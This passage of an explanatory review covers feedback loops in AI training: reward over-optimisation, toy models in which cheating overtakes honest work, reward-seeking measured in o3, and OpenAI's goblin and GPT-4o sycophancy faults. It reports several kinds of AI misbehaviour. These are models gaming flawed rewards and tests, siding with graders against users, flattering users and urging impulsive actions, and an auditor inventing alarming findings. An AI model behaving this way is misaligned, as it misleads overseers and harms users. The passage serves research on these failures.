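| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both studies used Common Crawl and the same main detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for AI-written pages it misses and human-written pages it flags by mistake. That correction alone seems too small to explain the gap between their estimates. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the true share were near 30%, the detector would flag only 10% of pages if it caught about three in ten AI-written pages. Differences in the flagging threshold and in which pages qualified probably contribute. Visokay and colleagues put their estimate between 22.9% and 24.4%, but the true uncertainty must be wider.

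New pages contain far more AI text than the web as a whole, much of which predates ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages that gave a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages give any date, and they aren't a random sample. In Amin and colleagues' model, which assumes no filtering, learning slows when the share of AI text exceeds one half. If the 35% figure is roughly right for new text in general, the share is still below that level.

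### The limits of detection

Filtering is difficult because detectors make mistakes on individual pages even when they track the overall trend well. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram agreed with its maker's commercial model on 96% of pages. Most pages show no signs of AI writing, so two detectors could agree this often and still disagree on many of the pages that do. On a scale that allows for chance agreement, the score was 0.61 out of 1. Another detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English.

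Myakala and colleagues tried to judge whole collections of text, so that mistakes about single documents would average out. Their score combines vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across several small language models. The simplest way of setting the threshold flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, and they had to recalibrate for legal, clinical and programming text, which is repetitive even when people write it.

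If developers clean training data with a detector that mistakes specialized human writing for machine text, they will make rare human content rarer. Myakala and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they removed more text than was synthetic.

### What the progress of frontier models can show

The share of AI text on the web rose from near zero to about a quarter. Over the same period, the best models kept improving, as the measurements of task length in the previous section show. If AI text at this level caused general collapse, models trained in these years should have become worse at most tasks, but they did not.

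One reason may be that AI text makes up a smaller share of training data than of the web. Developers filter what they collect, keep older data, and can favour well-connected sites, where AI text is least common. Even without filtering, the damage may be small. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they trained small models on contaminated text, though their synthetic text came from a single generation of models.

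AI text could be harmful despite the continued progress. Developers also used more computing power and better training methods, and models might have improved faster on cleaner data. Ordinary tests would also reveal little about rare content. If 1% of the questions in a test concern rare subjects and a model's accuracy on them falls from 60% to 30%, its overall score drops by only 0.3 points, which a slight improvement elsewhere would hide. Detecting such a loss would require asking successive models the same questions about rare subjects and comparing their answers with those of a model trained in the same way but without recent web text.

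## Experiments that optimise against an imperfect score

Developers can rarely measure directly how good a model's answers are, so they train and select using a proxy score, such as a test result or a prediction of what people will prefer. Errors in the score matter little while candidates differ greatly in real quality. Once all the candidates are about equally good, most of the differences in score come from errors.

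Suppose a developer picks the best of 1,000 candidates by a score equal to true quality plus random noise. Both follow bell curves around zero, and the noise has a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. If the spread of true quality is s, the share of the winner's score that reflects true quality is on average

s²/(s² + 1)

| Spread of true quality | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Noise share of the score | True quality of the best candidate |
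|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 10% | 9.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.13 | 96% | 0.65 |

In the last row, the developer gets only a fifth of the available improvement. But choosing wrongly among nearly equal options loses little, about half a point here. The greater danger is believing the score, which shows an improvement of 3.3.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and simulated a choice among three options, each scored with an error of spread 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, fixed a mistake in the simulation. The corrected average disappointment is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1, and 0.07 when they differ by 3. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

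Their remedy is to shrink each score towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, this means multiplying the winner's score by s²/(s² + 1), which requires an estimate of s. Another remedy, cross-fitting, uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to measure it. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared such corrections in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, but using the winner's result without correction worked best when they differed greatly.

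### Reward over-optimisation

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the chatbot to score higher on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

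They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

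Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the growing damage. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

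Random noise like that in the selection example can't cause this downturn, because a higher score there still means higher true quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

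The downturn also occurs without a feedback loop. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and only chooses from more of its answers, yet the gold score still falls.

A language model with six billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If models became more fragile near their performance limits, where they have less left to gain, the larger model's gold score should have turned down sooner. The experiments covered only these two language model sizes. Larger reward models gave a lower β.

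They varied the number of comparisons too, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward can never exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 0.01, the data allow a gain of at most 3.3σ from 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ from a million. A hundred times more data therefore raises the ceiling by little more than a third. Permitting a divergence much above ln(pM) can't raise it at all, and with an ordinary proxy it risks a downturn.

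Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The score rose roughly with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

The proof also shows that a proxy would produce no downturn if its score for each answer were the expected true reward given all the comparisons, the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. The true reward would then match the score on average, however hard a model optimised the score. Trained reward models only approximate this expectation, and the approximation is worst for answers unlike any in the comparisons.

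### Models that supply their own reward

A model can also train on its own judgement. Suppose it answers each question many times, and training rewards whichever answer is most common. If the most common answer is right on 70% of questions and a single attempt is right 60% of the time, training can raise accuracy to 70%. On the other 30%, the model learns to give the same wrong answer each time it is asked a given question. Because the reward measures agreement rather than correctness, the model could earn just as much by giving every question the same answer, and its accuracy would then collapse.

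In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on its own ratings, with no outside check on the reward. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times, from the same starting model and with the prompts in the same order, and no two runs ended alike. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a "Party loyalist", and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to declare its own answer complete and worth full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it did not test reasoning, but it shows that training can drift far when nothing outside the loop corrects the reward.

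The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and, in its usual form, divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If half the answers get 9 and half get 0, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. They are the same if half get 9 and half get 8. Once a model answers a prompt almost equally well every time, small errors in the ratings can therefore affect training as much as large differences in quality did before. Random errors mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias does not. The next section describes two cases in which this kind of bias reached ChatGPT users.

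A feedback loop can be unstable even when it uses outside labels. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (MGH CLAI, 2026) describes work at Massachusetts General Hospital in which agents repeatedly revised their own prompts to detect symptoms in clinical notes. The symptoms were shortness of breath (present in 23% of cases), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after COVID (3%). From round to round, the share of positive cases that the system found swung between 100% and 0%, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms.

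For brain fog, the system at one point had an accuracy of 95% but found none of the cases. Only 3% of the notes were cases, so answering "no" every time would have scored 97%, and the system must also have raised false alarms on about 2% of the notes. Rarity also makes the measurements erratic. Among 400 notes, 3% is only 12 cases, so missing one more lowers the share found by about eight percentage points but accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

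The group added a guiding agent that watched the process and pushed it back when it became too cautious. This made the swings larger because each correction overshot. A simpler remedy, letting the process finish and then picking the best round, prevented the failures. The chosen prompts outperformed word lists compiled by experts by 331% for brain fog and 7% for chest pain.

Choosing the best round is subject to the optimiser's curse, so that round's score needs to be confirmed on separate data. The study gives little support to the claim that learning systems become unstable near their performance limits, because the instability was associated with how rare the symptom was rather than how well the system already performed.

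### How reinforcement learning strengthens what already occurs

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model tries. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's initial tendencies affect later training, built a toy model of the consequences. The model chooses among a few actions, and each training step changes the weight of an action in proportion to

p·(r − average reward)

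where p is the probability of the action and r its reward. An action gains weight if it does better than average, and gains it faster if it is already common.

Suppose methods A and B both solve a task and earn a reward of 1, while anything else fails and earns 0. The model starts with A at 30% and B at 10%, so the average reward is 0.4. A receives a push of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and B receives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Although both methods are equally good, A pulls further ahead:

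| Failures | Method A | Method B | Uses of A for each use of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 |

This is bias amplification with a fully accurate reward. The amplification also grows as the model approaches its performance limit, which here is zero failures. But the pushes weaken along the way, and the last row takes several times as much training as all the rows above it.

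When A and B start out equal, chance determines which one prevails. Real training estimates each update from a sample of attempts, and the method that happens to appear more often in the first few samples tends to prevail. Larger samples and smaller steps reduce this effect. Early chance differences would also explain why Zhong's 60 runs ended so differently despite starting from the same model.

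In Geodesic's second example, the reward is flawed. Honest work solves 80% of the tasks and so earns 0.8 on average, while a way of cheating always earns 1. At first the model works honestly 24% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Honest work then gets a push of 0.14 and cheating gets 0.008. After much training, the model works honestly 99% of the time and still cheats 1% of the time. The average reward is now 0.802, slightly more than honest work earns, so the push on honest work is −0.002 and the push on cheating is +0.002. With enough further training, cheating replaces honest work.

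The reward was flawed from the start, but the flaw made almost no difference until the model neared the highest reward it could get without cheating. This is the clearest mechanism in these studies by which closeness to a limit could itself cause a failure, and it follows the same logic as selection among near-equal candidates. The failure requires that the model sometimes tries a way of cheating and can't learn to solve the remaining 20% of tasks. A more accurate reward removes the problem even at the limit.

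Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The toy models also show why observing language models in training may not be enough to tell whether they do. The reward depends on what a model does, not why, so models with different motives can behave identically throughout training and differ only in new situations.

### Reward-seeking and the spread of traits

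One such motive is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect it by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy is told that the grader rewards finishing the task while the developer's leadership values honesty, and the other is told the reverse. If the copies' behaviour then differs in line with what each was told the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must have caused the difference.

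Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, told the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
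| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers. Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

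The late version of o3 had gone through more training and was also closer to the best score that this training could give it, so the experiment can't show which of these explains the effect. The effect may also depend on the model or its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the finding by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

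The variety of the training tasks is another possible cause. If 10,000 training steps are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 steps of practice, and with a thousand kinds it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards, can get up to 10,000 steps in either case. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, models this effect mathematically and finds that reward-seeking can become dominant from a very small start if the training is varied enough. This result assumes that thinking about the grader improves scores on average and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Variety therefore favours general strategies, only some of which are harmful. The argument does not require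 a model to be near its limit.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, aims to replace such arguments with measurement. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that it held up in tests on different training set-ups and models.

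### Collapse in PPO training

An older problem in reinforcement learning arises instead because a learner's actions determine the data it trains on next, so the data change whenever the learner does. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that some methods also use their own predictions as training targets, so errors in those predictions can compound.

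PPO, a popular method that Gao and colleagues also used, makes several training passes over each batch of experience. It tries to prevent sudden changes by no longer reinforcing an action once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports that performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated movement tasks. Before a collapse, the network's last hidden layer distinguished fewer and fewer situations. Eventually its units stopped activating, and the network chose almost at random in every situation. By then it had also lost much of its ability to learn, so it did not recover.

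More passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner, even though the reward was the game's own score and not a proxy. Moalla and colleagues also found that PPO's safeguard stops working as the layer deteriorates, which speeds up the deterioration. Penalising changes in the layer's activity made the collapse less severe.

### Remedies and their measured effect

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It worked like early stopping, because it made the model settle at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings could change this result.

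Stopping early doesn't require perfect timing. On their best-of-n curve, a developer who stops 20% before or after the peak distance still gets 96% of the maximum gain. Going to twice the peak distance loses the whole gain. The peak is hard to find because it doesn't show up in the proxy score. Developers need some true judgements to locate it, or a rule such as that of Aouad and colleagues, which ties the permitted divergence to the amount of data.

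Fresh human labels address the cause, because a new reward model can learn from the answers that the optimised model now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit but did not measure it. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting the optimisation into k rounds with new labels adds β·d·ln k to the gold score and multiplies the highest achievable gold score by k. The formula assumes that real improvements never run out, so it can't hold for long, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

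Changing the form of the score can also help. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, using two different methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. In the best version, half of the training cases contained no bad behaviour to find, which kept false alarms low. That version scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0.

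In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four games with loopholes, including a flawed proxy score and a model's evaluation of itself, often learned to exploit them. If a monitor penalises the cheating it detects, the cheating it misses still earns full reward, and training may favour that instead. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from detected cheating but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Deleting them could also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model kept what it had learned about the intended task. They have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

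## Two training faults that reached ChatGPT users

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults in ChatGPT that it traced mainly to biased rewards. In one, its models mentioned goblins more and more often, and in the other, a model flattered its users. The goblin fault did little harm, but OpenAI recorded it in more detail.

### The growing use of "goblin"

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT sounded oddly familiar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

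OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared on 5 March, and complaints about goblins soon followed. One user posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* after seeing the word three times in four messages, once in the phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities, which added an instruction to be a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

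The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Particle.news' *OpenAI Blames Mis-Tuned Rewards* misreported this as 76.2% of a single dataset. Because the figure counts datasets, it shows how widespread the preference was but not how strong. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same answers and scoring them again.

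The reward probably strengthened an existing habit. The language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found mentions of goblins and gremlins in old chats and concluded that they began with GPT-4o, though one person's chat history is weak evidence. OpenAI also acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How the habit spread to other personalities

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. During training, however, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction as in answers with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. The rates could still have been very different. For example, a tenfold increase could take one group from 1% to 10% and the other from 0.01% to 0.1%.

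In actual use the rise was much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes in "goblin" mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

These figures don't contradict the parallel rise OpenAI reported, because they compare two released models and the rise occurred during training. But they show that the personality still mattered a great deal. The parallel rise could also have had a common cause, such as another reward that favoured the words with or without the instruction. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI has not reported one.

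Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version with small open models. They trained a model to mention goblins when its instructions gave it a particular persona. It then mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that persona and 0.4% under other instructions. The persona training had a larger effect under other instructions if the model had already learned the habit without any persona. That earlier training alone produced goblins in 46.4% of those answers, and the persona training raised the share to 68.0%.

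Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through example answers, whereas OpenAI's models acquired it through rewards. In a separate experiment, Zhao's team used rewards to train a model on programming tasks with a flawed grader. The model learned to cheat, doing so in 49.8% of answers under the training instructions and 53.6% under instructions that forbade cheating. Rewards can thus spread a behaviour to other instructions even if nobody reuses the model's answers as training examples.

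### The loop between models

OpenAI reuses such answers in training and describes the result as a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so the model writes those words more often. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the words become more common still.

Reinforcement learning is a feedback loop, and reusing a model's outputs in fine-tuning adds a longer one that can run from one model to the next. The habit could therefore continue after the reward that started it is gone.

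OpenAI measured the reward's preference and the parallel rise during training, but inferred the link through fine-tuning. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and on further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. But it did not say how many examples it found, trace them to answers the Nerdy reward had favoured, or report training a model without them.

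GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI withdrew that personality. The longer loop would produce this result, and so would the flawed reward if it was still part of GPT-5.5's training. Training two copies of the model with the same rewards, but removing the creature words from one copy's data, would show how much the reuse contributed. Without that comparison, the 175% rise can't be used to estimate the loop gain, because successive models differ in many ways besides the earlier models' answers in their training data.

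### Repairs that came one model late

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. In the feedback recursion, removing the reward reduces the new error added in each round, and filtering the data reduces the loop gain. Withdrawing the personality mainly removed the setting where the habit was most visible.

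GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction never to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer called this a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5 because its training had already instilled the habit. The other repairs address the cause for later models.

About four months passed between the first measurement and the withdrawal of Nerdy. Delay can make a controller's corrections overshoot, but here it allowed the fault to spread to another model. If a habit doubles with each model and the repair comes two models late, the habit is four times as common when the repair arrives.

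Simple tests could easily have missed this habit. The models used the words as metaphors, so asking about creatures was a poor test. The operators of Arena, a site where people compare models, confirmed from their own traffic that GPT models were using the words more. But *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from that week, describes an hour of direct questions that failed to bring the habit out. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure.

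### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

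Training a model like GPT-4o combines several rewards, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in reward weights can reverse what training encourages. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer and user ratings add two. If ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training discourages it. Above one third, the change becomes positive, so at 40% it is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training encourages flattery.

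The update's results on OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the automated tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

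Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less favourable account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Four said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

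### One badly weighted reward or several rounds of feedback

The update may have gone wrong without any feedback between models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the weight of such a reward in a live chatbot. The researchers trained three versions, with no, moderate or high weight on predicted "Love" reactions, and assigned users to them at random. Versions with more weight received more of these reactions, but the one with the highest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. A single round of training can therefore both improve users' ratings and introduce a fault.

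Flattery could also reinforce itself through user ratings. If a model starts to flatter people and they reward it, the next model learns from ratings of more flattering answers. People who dislike flattery may leave, which would tilt the ratings further. The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of" updates. This would fit a loop, but two updates can also get successively worse because each gives too much weight to what users like, even if neither learns from the other's answers.

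OpenAI's statements do not make clear how long it had been training the model on user ratings. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as normal practice and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published days later, calls the reward based on these ratings "additional". In a commentary with the same title, Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings this way, after collecting them for years.

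OpenAI could settle the question by training the April update twice with the same weighting, once on ratings of an older, less flattering model's answers and once on ratings of the latest model's answers. If both versions became equally sycophantic, the weighting would be enough to explain the fault. If the second became much worse, feedback between models would have contributed. Scoring all of GPT-4o's updates on the same questions would show when the flattery began, but outsiders can no longer do this because the most recent fixed copy available to them dates from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

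*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is evidence against unchecked growth from one release to the next, but a feedback loop could still exist if developers are now counteracting it. OpenAI, for one, began testing for sycophancy before release.

Users' preference for flattery could also influence later models through a company's decisions, even if no user ratings entered their training. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and then brought GPT-4o back after users objected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

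### What the company reports leave untested

Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could inspect the rewards, training data and traffic behind both faults. Its accounts therefore give a plausible mechanism and fairly precise dates for faults in a product in real use. But they include no comparison with a version of the same model trained without the suspected cause, so readers can't tell from them how much of either fault that cause explains.

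OpenAI also chooses what to publish and when. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that OpenAI explained the goblins in the same week that the published Codex instructions revealed the ban on creatures. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, describes a framework that OpenAI introduced that September for reporting misbehaviour sooner, even before fully explaining or fixing it. The first batch of reports covered six cases. Faster reports should help outsiders notice faults earlier, but a collection of known faults can't show how often training goes wrong.

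Neither account includes a test of whether closeness to a performance limit mattered. GPT-5.4 was newer than GPT-5.1 and mentioned goblins more, but its training differed in other ways too. The choice of HH more closely resembles the selection problem described in the previous section. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. If those versions were nearly equal in quality, a bias in what users liked could easily have determined which one was chosen, but the published accounts don't give the scores. To test whether closeness to the limit matters, OpenAI would have to apply the same biased reward to weaker and stronger versions of one model and compare how much more sycophantic each became.

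## Policing, recommendation and human judgement as feedback loops

ChatGPT's users entered its feedback loop by rating answers, but people can also enter a loop when a model's predictions change how others treat them. In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and officers record the crimes they find there. The software then uses those records to make its next forecast.

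*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this loop for drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac applied a national health survey to a synthetic population of the city and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal.

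That result arose without feedback, because the forecasts reproduced a bias in the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others then widened. The feedback was bounded, however, because the simulated records for a place could never exceed 1.2 times the real ones.

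The loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that even representative crime records would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed patrols. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues found biased loops in simulations that started from completely random data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated Baltimore and found that patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. But these are all simulations, and The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study used no predictions from a working deployment. It also noted that independent reviews were rare because vendors had not released their raw data.

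### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models predictive policing as an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day, the model draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district, and returns the ball to the urn. If the patrol discovers a crime, the model adds another ball of the same colour.

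If the two districts have equal crime rates, A's expected share of the balls never changes, so the urn has no tendency to move towards an even split. The final split depends on chance in the early records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's final share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it starts with 100 of each, A's share ends between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs.

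Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give A 52% of them, but in the urn A's share eventually approaches 100%. How soon this happens depends on what the software does with old records. If both districts start with equal numbers of records, and each round adds as many as there were at the start, A's share of patrols is approximately:

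| Rounds | All records kept | Only the latest round used | All records kept, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 72% | 52% |
| 50 | 58% | 99% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 65% | practically 100% | 52% |

Keeping old data greatly slows the drift, as it does in model retraining. PredPol's algorithm used a sliding window of past records, so it falls somewhere between the two uncorrected columns.

The correction in the last column discards a larger share of discovered crimes where patrols are more frequent. With two districts, the software keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software keeps 10% of A's discoveries and 90% of B's. The effect of the patrols cancels out, and new records arrive in the ratio 11 to 10. But when patrols are very uneven, the correction discards most of the data (about 98% at a 99 to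 1 split), so a badly skewed system recovers slowly. It also can't remove bias in what officers do on arrival, such as searching harder or arresting more readily in one district.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols in the same way. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. In the example, if reports make up half of all records and are split 11 to 10, A's share settles at about 55%. If they make up only a tenth, it settles at about 70%. Lum and Isaac note that reports can also be biased, because people who distrust the police may report less.

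### Field trials of predictive policing

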